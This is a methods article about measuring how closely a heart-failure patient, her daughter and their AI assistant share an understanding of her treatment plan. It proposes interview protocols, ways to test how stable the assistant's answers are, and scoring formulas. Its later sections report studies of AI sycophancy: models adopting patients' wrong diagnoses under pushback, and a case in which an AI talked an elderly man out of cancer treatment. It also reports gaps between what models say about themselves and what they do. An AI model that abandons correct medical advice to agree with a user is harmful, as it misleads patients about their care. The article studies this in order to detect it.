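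In this family, the cards might include "notices that her ankles are worse", "decides whether to call", "calls the nurse" and "changes the tablet dose". The piles would be for the mother, the daughter, the assistant, the nurse and "not sure". If the mother puts "calls the nurse" in her daughter's pile and the daughter puts it in her mother's, each expects the other to call, and the nurse may not be called at all. Sorting eight cards takes a few minutes, and somebody can read them out if the mother's eyesight is poor.

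It helps to have people talk while they sort. In *Exploring healthcare providers' mental models of the infection prevention "patient zone"*, nurses and doctors explained their thinking aloud as they sorted items from the hospital environment into those inside and outside the "patient zone", an area defined for infection control. The researchers compared the sorts with one another and with those of two specialists, and used the comments to find out why people had sorted as they did. The mother might correctly put "changes the tablet dose" in the nurse's pile but add "except at weekends, when she's off", an exception the sort alone would not show.

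Priority rankings are quicker still. The mother and daughter each rank the six concepts by importance, which shows what they would attend to first if they couldn't do everything. But a ranking forces an order on things that may matter equally, and two people can give the same order for different reasons. Both might rank calling the nurse first, with the daughter thinking of a two-kilogram weight gain and the mother thinking of a collapse.

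### Agreement scales

An agreement scale is a list of statements with a fixed set of answers, usually from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It can cover the plan itself ("An extra water tablet is fine on a puffy day"), and the answers are then quick and easy to compare. However, people don't have to connect one concept with another, and they may guess the right answer if a statement sounds suspicious.

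On other agreement scales, people rate how well their team understands things. van Rensburg and colleagues built the Five-Factor Perceived Shared Mental Model Scale from more than 300 items in earlier studies. Its 20 statements all begin "Team members have a similar understanding about" and end with phrases such as "the technology needed to complete our tasks" or "each other's individual strengths and weaknesses". Four statements cover each of five subjects, which are roughly Cannon-Bowers and colleagues' original four plus time.

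The scale takes a few minutes and needs no task analysis, so the same questions can go to any team. It was statistically consistent in tests on working adults, the last of which included 340 people from 100 teams. But its topics overlap a good deal. The factors for carrying out tasks and for timing correlated at 0.84, so scoring them separately would add little. Some statements, such as the one about "our deadlines", would also sound odd to a patient and caregiver at home.

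A bigger problem is that the scale measures only perceived agreement, which can be mistaken, as van Rensburg and colleagues warn. They argue that perceptions are still worth measuring, and cite research in which perceived sharing was associated with greater team viability (roughly, a team's capacity to keep working together) and actual sharing with better performance. A family might care about both, but only actual sharing matters for whether the mother takes the right pills.

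### Asking what people would do

A "what would you do if" question describes a situation and asks for the next step, such as "On Monday you weighed 70 kilograms. On Thursday you weigh 72.1, and you feel fine. What do you do?" The answer connects the weight, the rule and the call, and it tests the part of a mental model that predicts what should happen next. The format is close to ordinary conversation, so a tired person can manage several questions. The main weakness is that the answer a patient gives a nurse at two in the afternoon may not match what she does alone at six in the morning.

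Having the patient perform the task is even better, where possible. Researchers in Spain tested 415 people aged 70 or over hospitalized with heart failure on six practical tasks, such as standing on a scale, writing down their weight and picking out their diuretic from several drug boxes. NEJM Journal Watch reported that only two thirds could use a scale and many overestimated their abilities. Only about 5% could do all six tasks.

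Zhu and colleagues found a similar gap. A month after leaving hospital, patients who had received usual care rated their self-care at an average of 39 on a scale from 9 to 45, but completed a median of three tasks out of six. It would therefore be unwise to rely on the mother's word that she knows which tablet is which, since asking her to point to the right one takes ten seconds.

In teach-back, a patient restates the plan in her own words, and the nurse corrects any mistakes and asks again. It takes a few minutes and feels like part of a normal appointment. But a patient with a good memory can repeat a sentence without understanding it. Each correction also changes the mental model that the nurse is trying to measure, so the first answer is the one to score.

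The programme that Zhu and colleagues studied combined something like teach-back with practice on simulated situations. Nurses trained patients together with their caregivers, checked their understanding on several days, and required them to show that they had understood the key points before the hospital phase ended. After three months, these patients could do a median of five tasks, up from two, compared with a median of three under usual care. The trial can't show how much the situations or the checks contributed, because patients in the programme also got recording forms, help with judging swelling, and weekly phone calls at first. It also doesn't show how well such questions measure a mental model, but it does suggest that people in their seventies with heart failure can cope with them.

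### How much the choice of method matters

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus pooled 23 studies covering 1,511 teams to test whether the results depended on how researchers had measured shared mental models. They looked separately at team process (what members do together, such as planning, coordinating and backing one another up) and team performance (how well the team meets its goals). The correlations below are corrected for measurement error, with the number of samples in brackets.

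| How researchers elicited the models | Correlation with process | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity ratings of pairs | 0.27 (6) | 0.23 (9) |
| Concept maps and card sorts | 0.17 (3) | 0.31 (6) |
| Questionnaires and rating scales | −0.05 (5) | 0.39 (6) |

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus conclude that a measure predicts process only if it captures structure, the way a person's concepts connect. The correlation with process was 0.05 in the nine samples where researchers had not tried to represent structure, and 0.31 in three samples that used Pathfinder, an algorithm that turns ratings of concept pairs into a network of links.

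A plausible reason is that importance ratings don't show how a person links the concepts. The mother and daughter might both give all six concepts top marks. But to coordinate, the daughter has to predict what her mother will do when her mother's ankles swell, and that depends on whether her mother links swollen ankles to the nurse or to the ibuprofen in the cupboard.

But the evidence for this explanation is weak. The six samples behind the 0.27 contained 271 teams in all, so sampling error alone could move the figure by about 0.1 in either direction, enough to make the difference between pair ratings and card sorts uncertain. The questionnaire studies also disagreed widely, with most of the estimated true correlations between −0.52 and 0.43, so an average of −0.05 doesn't mean that every questionnaire is useless. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus advise against drawing fine distinctions between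 particular methods until there is more research.

For performance, the order is reversed, with questionnaires first, so this analysis gives no reason to prefer pair ratings for predicting whether the mother stays well. It also covers only similarity between team members, because the researchers left out studies that compared people only with an expert. They concede that pair ratings and card sorts are least practical in some of the settings where shared models matter most, including medical ones.

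Comparing methods across studies is difficult because the teams and tasks differ too. Resick and colleagues avoided this problem by using three methods on the same people. They had 56 teams of four students run a simulated city called Pantherville, with each student responsible for one area, such as the budget or public works. After three rounds, an earthquake hit the city. The researchers timed how long each team took to build power plants, clear damaged land and build hospitals, all of which had become urgent.

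Later in the session, each student rated all 45 pairs of the ten key decisions, ranked the ten by priority, and rated the importance of each one separately. The researchers calculated how similar teammates' answers were to each other and to those of three experts from the research team. Teams that scored high on one method mostly did not score high on the others, as they should have if the three methods measured the same thing.

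| Methods compared | Correlation for similarity | Correlation for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pair ratings and rankings | 0.42 | −0.05 |
| Pair ratings and importance ratings | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Rankings and importance ratings | 0.02 | 0.37 |

How closely a team's rankings matched barely predicted how closely its importance ratings matched, even though the same people had answered about the same ten decisions within minutes. Rankings and importance ratings were also bad at separating agreement from accuracy. Similarity and accuracy correlated at more than 0.6 with each method, compared with 0.37 for the networks that Pathfinder built from the pair ratings. The measure has to be able to show high agreement and low accuracy at the same time, because a family may share an error.

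Only the networks predicted how quickly teams adapted to the earthquake, mainly through their accuracy. Teams with more accurate networks responded faster and ended with more inhabitants, while similarity alone predicted neither. Accuracy made the most difference when teammates' networks were dissimilar, and almost none when they were very similar. Resick and colleagues suggest that when a problem can be solved in several ways, a team needs accurate models or similar ones, but not necessarily both. That rule would be dangerous for medication, because a mother and daughter who wrongly agree on a second tablet may get no warning until the mother faints, whereas the students could watch their population fall and change course.

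"Predicted" is also too strong a word here. The students completed the measures after two of the three rounds that followed the earthquake, so some teams may have had better models because they had already responded well. The sessions lasted about four hours, and Resick and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue may have affected the answers, especially the pair ratings. If rating 45 pairs can tire twenty-year-olds, a 78-year-old with heart failure should be asked to rate far fewer.

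One method may therefore find a divergence that another does not. The mother and daughter could give identical importance ratings, differ sharply on the link between ibuprofen and swollen ankles, and both say they would call the nurse after a two-kilogram weight gain. All three results could be correct. A clinic should state which method produced a score, and use the same method each time if it wants to know whether the family's understanding has changed. Finding no difference on one quick measure is not enough to conclude that family members understand the plan in the same way.

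### A short protocol for a family

The protocol below is a proposal that nobody has tested on a family. It combines methods that researchers have mostly tried separately, on students and on staff at work. A nurse or researcher questions the mother and the daughter separately on the same day, before they have compared notes and without the assistant's help. Separate questioning is important because Mickelson and colleagues found in their interviews that caregivers often answer for the patient or add to what she says.

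1. Ask an open question: "Tell me what you do about the heart failure on an ordinary day, and what you'd do if it got worse." Write down the answer without correcting it, and note anything that is not among the six concepts.
2. Describe four situations and ask what she would do in each: a gain of 2.1 kilograms in three days, ankles more swollen than usual, a sore knee with only ibuprofen in the house, and a puffy day when a second water tablet seems tempting. Ask the daughter what she would do in the same situations.
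3. Have her sort about eight cards by who is responsible, with a pile for "not sure", and ask her to talk as she sorts.
4. Read out the 15 pairs and ask how each is related, using a scale with a direction and allowing "don't know".
5. Ask one question about perceived agreement: "How many of the four situations do you think your daughter answered the same way as you?"

The questions should take each person around twenty minutes. The open question comes first because every later question reveals part of the list. The pairs come after the situations because hearing "ibuprofen" and "swollen ankles" together might make the mother suspect a connection.

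If the patient is tired, she can do the pair ratings the next day or skip them. The ratings are the best-supported way to capture structure, but most of the evidence comes from people much younger and healthier than she is. The situations and the cards are a better use of her energy because they deal with things that somebody will have to do. The last question takes almost no effort and could expose the kind of false confidence that researchers found in parents and doctors on a children's ward.

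The nurse should save corrections until both women have finished, unless either of them mentions something dangerous that is already happening, such as taking ibuprofen every night for the knee. The nurse should deal with that at once, even though the rest of the measurement will be less clean.

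## Questioning the AI assistant and checking that its answers are stable

The nurse can ask the AI assistant almost the same questions. It will rate pairs of concepts, sort the eight jobs by who is responsible and describe what to do about a weight gain of 2.1 kilograms. A few questions need adapting. "What would you do?" becomes "What should I do?", because the assistant has no symptoms of its own. Instead of answering the question about perceived agreement, the assistant is asked to guess the mother's answers, which is harder. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, had three language models work out from transcripts what two people on a search task believed. The models handled simple exchanges but made systematic errors about where things were.

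A bigger difference is that a questionnaire samples the one mental model the mother has of her plan, while the assistant's answer depends on the wording of the question, the conversation so far, the documents it has, its memory settings and the model version the company is running that day. If the daughter has uploaded the clinic's letter, the assistant can answer from it. In a blank conversation, it can only describe what heart failure plans usually contain.

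### Testing the assistant the family uses

The test should therefore use the assistant as the family has set it up, with the family's documents and conversations. Testing the language model alone could miss both the letter and anything misleading the mother has typed.

Researchers can test the products that patients use but can't control them. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, put 150 questions about breathing problems to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 through their public websites. They could confirm only the model name on the screen, since the companies can change the exact version and the hidden instructions without telling anyone. They switched off memory where they could and uploaded no documents. This made the comparison fair, but the results are for assistants without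 information about the patient.

The stability of a model's answers can also depend on how people access it. In *Can GPT replace human raters?*, Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025) had older GPT models rate metaphors in two separate sessions. Ratings from the two sessions correlated above 0.90 through OpenAI's programming interface, where the researchers could turn down the randomness, but between 0.66 and 0.91 through the ChatGPT website. An assistant tested through a programming interface may therefore look steadier than the one on the daughter's phone.

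Nobody has tried the following procedure on a family's assistant, but each step answers a problem that researchers have run into.

1. Fix the set-up and write it down: the product, the model name, the date, the memory settings, and the documents and conversations it can draw on. Use a dated version that doesn't change, if there is one. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, could do this for only five of 41 models.
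2. With the family's consent, copy that material into a new conversation for every run. Otherwise earlier answers influence later ones, and the test questions end up in the family's own history.
3. Ask every item 20 times, using five wordings that mean the same thing and four runs of each. Shuffle the items and the answer options every time.
4. Do this once as the mother, with her documents and conversations, and once as the daughter, with hers.
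5. Repeat the most important items with an opinion attached, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and with a plain "Are you sure?"
6. Send realistic messages and compare the advice with the questionnaire answers.
7. Report the spread of the answers as well as the average.

The 15 pairs, four situations and eight cards make 27 items, so steps 3 and 4 alone produce 1,080 answers. A program can collect them easily, but doing it by hand on a phone would be tedious. A clinic without a programmer could ask only about the situations and the cards, five times as each woman, which takes ten conversations.

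### Calculating run-to-run consistency

Run-to-run consistency measures how often an AI gives the same answers when someone repeats or rewords the same questions. For one link, it is the share of runs that gave the most common result. For example, the assistant rates from −4 to 4 whether swollen ankles make a call to the nurse more or less necessary, and the nurse has decided beforehand that a rating of 2 or higher counts as a link. If the link is present in 14 of 20 runs, its consistency is 14/20, or 70%. If it were present in only 2 of 20, consistency would be 90%, because the assistant would have left it out in the other 18. The lowest possible value is 50%, when the link is present in half the runs.

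Twenty runs give only a rough figure. For 14 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval is about 48% to 85%, even if every run is independent. The result may also differ between wordings. Suppose the link appeared in all four runs with two of the wordings, in three with a third, in two with a fourth, and in only one with the fifth, "My ankles are like balloons. Is there more reason to ring the nurse, or less?" If that is how the mother talks, 70% overstates how often the assistant would make the link for her. Four runs could easily mislead, so the nurse should repeat that wording before drawing a conclusion.

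Many studies instead report the percentage of questions on which two answers match. Xiao and colleagues asked each question in two rounds about ten days apart, and the two answers were clinically consistent for 94% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 85% with Grok 4.1. For the link above, where the 20 runs split 14 to 6, two runs picked at random would match only 56% of the time, which is (14 × 13 + 6 × 5) / (20 × 19). The figure to compare with these results is therefore 56%, not the link's consistency of 70%.

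The mother may ask about her ankles every week, so she needs an assistant that gets the answer right every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this for 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. If a model answers a question correctly in c of n runs, the chance that k runs picked from them are all correct is

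C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from c. For the link that is present in 14 of 20 runs, the chance that it appears in all of four runs is C(14, 4) / C(20, 4) = 1,001 / 4,845, or 21%.

The questions came in groups of four close variants. To count as consistently right, a model had to answer all four variants correctly in each of four runs, for a total of 16 correct answers.

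| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently. That average would have been only about 60% if their errors had been random, but the errors clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, and half from questions that it got right only some of the time. Repeating a question can reveal only the inconsistent errors, so advice that is stable but wrong has to be caught by checking it against the reference model.

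These scores probably understate how well the models would do on a treatment plan. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. On questions without pictures, the nine best models were consistently right on 83% to 97% of the groups. Wrong answers are a greater concern when a family sends photographs of a pill box.

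In 8% of the wrong answers, the model had accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a question and ignored a changed detail, for instance by giving the textbook solution to an altered riddle. An assistant could make the same mistake with the mother's plan. Some heart failure patients adjust their own diuretic when their weight rises, but she must not. An assistant that falls back on common advice could tell her to take a second tablet, even if it has been given her letter.

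### How much the wording matters

Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked about the treatments. When they asked the same question twice, the two answers drew the same conclusion from the evidence 76.2% of the time. When one question was positive ("Does this work?") and the other negative ("Does this not work?"), agreement fell to 72.0%. The negative wording increased disagreement, but most of the disagreement occurred even when the wording stayed the same. Some of it may come from the language model that judged the conclusions. The gap between the two agreement rates was three percentage points for single questions and nearly eight in four-turn conversations, where the simulated patient kept pressing the same view. Whether the questions used technical or plain language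 made no significant difference, which is mildly reassuring for patients who describe their symptoms in everyday words.

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), by contrast, found no effect from rewording. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose between two options in clinical cases, ten times for each wording. New wordings changed their choices no more often than repeating the same wording did. The choices changed sharply only when the researchers reversed the patient's values in the description. The two results may differ because a question like "Does this not work?" hints at an answer, unlike a neutral paraphrase. The models in the second experiment were also newer, and they had only two options.

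An average score can stay the same while individual answers change. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports a test of four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Paraphrasing did not change their accuracy, but it changed between 8% and 23% of their answers, so roughly as many must have gone from wrong to right as from right to wrong. These systems are specialised, so the figures don't carry over to a family's assistant, but its answers could vary in the same way. If in some runs the assistant drops the link between swollen ankles and the nurse but gains the one between salt and weight, its average score stays the same while the mother gets different advice.

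An assistant can also repeat its answers consistently and still contradict itself. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), a model called Scout gave the same answer about 93% of the time when asked again, but contradicted itself on about 21% of personality items with opposite meanings. Both rates were higher than people's. The nurse should therefore include a few opposite statements, such as "An extra water tablet is fine on a puffy day" and "She should never take an extra water tablet", to check whether the assistant agrees with whatever statement it is given.

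### Who is asking, and what they already believe

Flathers and colleagues gave 41 models the same 19 mental health cases in three versions, written as if by a clinician, a relative and the patient. Only one drug has US approval for binge-eating disorder. When asked simply what they would recommend, the models mentioned that drug in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% of answers to relatives and 18% of answers to patients. When asked directly about medication, they recommended it at fairly similar rates (91%, 83% and 79%), so a patient would usually hear about the drug only by asking about medication.

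Part of this difference may come from writing style. The clinician's version was in medical shorthand and the patient's had typing errors, so the models could have been responding to either the role or the style. The distinction hardly matters for this family, because the mother and daughter differ in both. The nurse shouldn't average the assistant's answers to the two women into one profile, because each woman sees only the answers it gives her.

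The asker's opinions can affect an AI's answers more than the asker's role does. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to shift its answers towards the user's expressed view. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) begins with the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia. In 2025 an AI wrongly convinced him that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. His son, who rightly disagreed, got opinions from two doctors who had written a study that the AI cited, and both contradicted the AI. Riley still agreed closely with the AI and refused treatment until it was too late, and he died of the cancer.

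Manoranjan and colleagues had nine models diagnose 1,391 cases. A simulated patient then insisted three times on a wrong diagnosis without mentioning any new symptoms. The models switched to the patient's diagnosis in 23% of conversations, and in 32% when that diagnosis was close to the right one. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna did best, switching to a close but wrong diagnosis in 11% and 16% of conversations.

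Pushback alone also changed answers. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 42% of the conversations about a close but wrong diagnosis, usually to one the patient hadn't suggested. Patients who only expressed doubt changed the diagnosis more often than most of those who proposed one. The procedure therefore includes "Are you sure?" Without that question, the nurse might attribute a change to the mother's belief when any objection would have caused it.

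Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, found much lower rates in 1.2 million trials with five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models gave in to a false claim in 2.5% of trials when the original question included it, and in 7.0% when a user made the claim after the model had answered correctly. These were general medical questions with one round of pushback, which is an easier test than three rounds on a difficult diagnosis. Putting the verified answer in the model's instructions reduced the rate after pushback only from 7.8% to 6.3%, so uploading the clinic's letter may not be enough protection. The rates varied more between questions than between models, so a family can't rely on a published rate for its assistant and has to test the points in its own plan.

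The nurse knows from the interviews with the mother and daughter which opinions to test. If the mother thinks that ibuprofen brings swelling down, the test message could be "I take ibuprofen for my ankles because it gets the swelling down. That's right, isn't it?" The nurse then compares the reply with the answer to a neutral question. An assistant that changes its answer to agree with the mother will appear to share her mental model, although it has only repeated her belief.

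Relatives' opinions can also influence the answer. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the health product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In borderline cases, adding that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor raised the share of changed recommendations from 3% to 13%. Nearly all of the changed answers were still medically acceptable, and the effect was not significant in clear-cut cases. But swollen ankles without much weight gain could well be a borderline case, and a daughter might naturally type "Mum's ankles are always like that".

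An opinion that a user states in one conversation can also affect answers in later ones. *PersistBench* (2026) uses the term "memory-induced sycophancy" for cases where a user's stored belief sways an answer that should be neutral. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports experiments in which memory systems carried users' mistakes into later answers. This happened much less when the user had explicitly admitted the mistake. If the mother told the assistant in spring that ibuprofen helps her ankles, and the assistant saved the remark, a test with memory switched off would miss any effect on later answers.

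### Whether its ratings mean anything

Pair ratings are useful only if the assistant's ratings reflect meaning in roughly the same way as people's, and for everyday words they do. *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (2026) compares ratings by several models with human ratings of how closely 659 pairs of words are related. The correlations were 0.82 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.84 for DeepSeek-V4 and 0.85 for GPT-4.1-mini. Averaging the ratings of three models raised the correlation to 0.88. DeepSeek-V4 came slightly closer to the human ratings when told to give its reasons before the number than when told to give the number first.

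Models resemble people less closely in the structure of their ratings, meaning the pattern of which things are close to which. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found that models matched people's ratings of individual sentences fairly well, but the structure of those ratings much less well. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) reports that larger models came closer to the structure of human ratings of 766 words, though not evenly across different aspects of meaning. Structure is the most important part of the method, because DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that it was what predicted how well teams coordinated. None of these experiments used the concepts in a treatment plan. Including a clinic document in the conversation might bring the assistant's structure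 closer to the nurse's, but someone would have to test that.

Twenty runs of an assistant also can't be treated as answers from twenty people. In *CogGym* (2026), a model's repeated answers varied much less than answers from different people. A narrow spread shows that one respondent is consistent, rather than that several respondents agree. If the assistant's answers vary, its agreement with the mother can look higher or lower by chance, so comparisons between them have to allow for that variation.

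### Comparing its answers with its advice

An assistant can answer a questionnaire well and then give advice that doesn't match its answers. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models old medical recommendations together with the updated guidelines. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98% of 1,709 changes but fully applied only 78% of them in its advice. Many of the incomplete answers were still safe, since 92% of all its answers were clinically correct. A family faces the same problem when the nurse halves the dose and the daughter uploads the new letter alongside the old one. The assistant may correctly answer "Has the dose changed?" but then use the old dose when asked for a weekly pill list.

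*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in conversations built around 32,155 recommendations. GPT-5 could identify the recommendation in 79% of the conversations but followed it in 63%. For DeepSeek-R1 the figures were 90% and 50%. The gap partly reflects the difference between the tasks, because recognising a recommendation that is already in a conversation is easier than applying it unprompted. Both models are also now old. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) found a smaller gap within single answers about cancer care. In 3% to 9% of cases, depending on the model, the model's reasoning included the right next step but its final decision didn't follow it.

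Some of an assistant's answers can seem contradictory because they assume different circumstances. Flathers and colleagues had 29 models rate treatments from −3 to 3 for the same cases on which they had given advice. Depending on the model, 3% to 14% of the recommendations were for treatments that the model had rated below zero. However, the ratings were about first choices, and the advice often came with conditions. Deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder had an average rating of −1.8, yet models recommended it in 95% of answers to a question about procedures. Nearly all the answers that mentioned it reserved it for patients whom other treatments had failed. To avoid false alarms, the nurse should describe the same circumstances in the questionnaire and in the messages.

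A realistic message from the mother might be "Knee's terrible today and my feet are up like balloons. There's some ibuprofen in the drawer, shall I have a couple?" She doesn't mention heart failure, the plan or the nurse, so the assistant has to make the connections itself. The nurse checks whether the reply warns her against taking ibuprofen and tells her to call. If the assistant can set reminders, the nurse should also try "Feeling puffy, can you update my tablets?" and check what it changes.

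The assistant's answers about what it would do itself deserve the least trust. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' predictions of their own behaviour from a description of the situation correlated with that behaviour at 0.04 when the question was direct, and at 0.22 with the best indirect method. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.14 between how guarded models rated themselves and how guarded people found them. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that for some traits, higher self-ratings went with less of the behaviour. These traits have little to do with treatment plans, but some cards in the sorting task also require the assistant to describe its own behaviour. If the assistant puts "calls the nurse" in its own pile, somebody should ask it to send a test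 message and check that it arrives.

### Is there a mental model to measure?

One objection is that a questionnaire given to a language model measures only patterns in text. Leaflets about heart failure often mention swollen ankles and calls to the nurse together, so a model trained on such text could rate the pair as closely related without any organised knowledge of why fluid matters. A person's ratings are evidence of something that also guides her behaviour, but it is in doubt whether this is true of a language model's ratings. The weak link between models' self-reports and their behaviour supports the objection. Researchers have a similar disagreement about whether models represent what other people believe. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz note that some think this ability has already emerged from training, while others say that good test scores are not enough to show it.

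The family acts on what the assistant writes. If it tells the mother that ibuprofen will help her ankles and she takes it, her kidneys will retain the same amount of salt and water whatever happened inside the program. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) takes this practical view. It defines an agent's "understanding" as only the representations the agent maintains and the actions it produces, and it distinguishes between human mental models, machine representations and compatible actions.

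This reply works well for the situations and the realistic messages, because the family does receive text like that. It works less well for the 15 pair ratings, since the mother will never ask her assistant for a number between −4 and 4. Those ratings are worth collecting only if they predict the advice, which step 6 of the procedure tests. If the assistant rates ibuprofen as making swelling worse and then tells her to take two tablets for her knee, the nurse should judge the assistant by its advice.

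## Scoring convergence between each pair of parties

After the interviews and the repeated runs, the nurse has three sets of answers about the same six concepts, one each from the mother, the daughter and the assistant. A convergence score measures how alike two of these sets are. Researchers use several formulas, and the choice of formula can change which pair looks closest.

### Counting shared links

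The simplest score needs only a list of links from each party. Suppose the nurse asks the mother and the daughter separately to draw the five most important links between the concepts. The nurse also asks the assistant for five links in each of 20 runs and keeps the five it gives most often.

| Link | Mother | Daughter | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning weight – call to the nurse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
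| Water tablet – morning weight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Salt – swollen ankles | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ibuprofen – swollen ankles | Yes | No | Yes |
| Swollen ankles – call to the nurse | Yes | No | No |
| Water tablet – swollen ankles | No | Yes | Yes |
| Salt – morning weight | No | Yes | Yes |

The score for two parties is the number of links they share, divided by the number of distinct links that either of them drew:

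S = C / (L1 + L2 − C)

Here C is the number of shared links, and L1 and L2 are the numbers of links each party drew. Subtracting C keeps the shared links from being counted twice. The mother and the daughter share three links, so their score is 3 / (5 + 5 − 3) = 3/7, or 0.43. A score of 0 means the two parties share no links, and 1 means they drew exactly the same links.

| Pair | Shared links | Distinct links | Score |
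|---|---|---|---|
| Mother and daughter | 3 | 7 | 0.43 |
| Mother and assistant | 3 | 7 | 0.43 |
| Daughter and assistant | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |

Ecologists call this formula the Jaccard index. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, used it to measure how often bird species live on the same islands of Vanuatu. The formula leaves out links that neither party drew, which is sensible here. If it counted them as matches, the mother and daughter would match on 11 of the 15 possible links, or 73%, and eight of those 11 would be links that neither of them drew.

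Team researchers usually average the pair scores, which would give this family 0.51. That figure doesn't show that the mother differs from the other two while the daughter and the assistant largely agree. The problem gets worse in larger groups. Lim and Klein print every pair score for one team of eight soldiers. The average is 0.27, but the pairs range from 0.08 to 0.53, and two of the soldiers scored below 0.25 with everyone. With three parties there are only three scores, so the nurse can report them all.

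The list of links should accompany the scores. The daughter and the assistant agree most, but neither links swollen ankles to calling the nurse (whether that is a mistake depends on the reference model). A shared link, like a rating without a direction, can also hide a disagreement. The mother and the assistant both link ibuprofen to swollen ankles, but one may mean that it causes the swelling and the other that it relieves it. If the nurse labels each link with its direction and counts only those with matching labels, the mother and the assistant share two links out of eight, and their score falls to 0.25. Lim and Klein acknowledge the same weakness in their measure, which recorded how related two statements were but not whether one caused the other.

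Resick and colleagues used a different score, closeness, which compares two networks one concept at a time. Each concept, such as salt, has a set of neighbours in each network, the concepts that party linked to it. Closeness is the overlap between the two parties' sets, averaged across all the concepts. If overlap again means shared neighbours divided by distinct neighbours, the mother's closeness is 0.49 to the assistant and 0.40 to her daughter, although the two pairs tie at 0.43 on shared links. Most of the difference comes from ibuprofen. The mother and the assistant each gave it one neighbour, the same one, so they match perfectly on a concept that carries a sixth of the weight in the average.

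*Pathfinder Networks*, a guide to the software many team researchers use, notes that closeness has a practical disadvantage because nobody has worked out how it is distributed by chance. The software therefore reports the number of links two networks share, divided by the number of distinct links across both.

### From ratings to links

The protocol for the family also includes ratings of all 15 pairs of concepts. To turn these ratings into links, the nurse could set a cutoff, as she did when she checked the assistant's consistency. She could also use the Pathfinder algorithm, which keeps a direct link between two concepts only if no indirect path is shorter.

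Pathfinder works with distances, so the first step is to turn the ratings round:

distance = highest possible rating − rating + lowest possible rating

On a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (strongly related), a rating of 7 becomes a distance of 1. Suppose the mother rates salt and swollen ankles at 7, swollen ankles and the call to the nurse at 5, and salt and the call at 3. The distances are 1, 3 and 5. The direct route from salt to the call has length 5, but the route through swollen ankles has length 1 + 3 = 4, so Pathfinder drops the direct link. The remaining links form a chain from salt to swollen ankles to the call. Plausibly, she sees salt as a reason to call only because it causes swelling. Lim and Klein illustrate the algorithm with the same three distances.

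Adding distances assumes that the step from 6 to 7 on the rating scale is as large as the step from 2 to 3, but few people use a scale so evenly. The software manual, *Pathfinder 9.0*, therefore recommends a setting that uses only the order of the ratings and measures a path by its longest link. This can change which links are kept. Suppose a direct link has a length of 4 and the indirect path has links of 2 and 3. If the distances are added, the indirect path has a length of 5 and the direct link stays. If only the longest link counts, the indirect path has a length of 3 and the direct link is removed. Another setting limits the number of links in an indirect path. The nurse must use the same settings for everyone, or differences between the settings will look like differences between people.

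One drawback of Pathfinder for this family is that it normally connects every concept to at least one other, however weak the ratings. The daughter drew no line to ibuprofen, which suggests that she doesn't know it matters. If she had instead rated ibuprofen at 2 with the water tablet and at 1 with everything else, Pathfinder would have linked it to the tablet. Recording her "don't know" answers as missing prevents this, because the program never turns a missing rating into a link.

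The other drawback is that the program doesn't accept negative numbers, and the ratings run from −4 to 4. Dropping the minus signs would make the mother's −3 for ibuprofen and swelling identical to her daughter's 3. Adding 5 to every rating would make them all positive, but a strong negative relation would then count as no relation. When ratings can be positive or negative, it is better to compare the numbers themselves.

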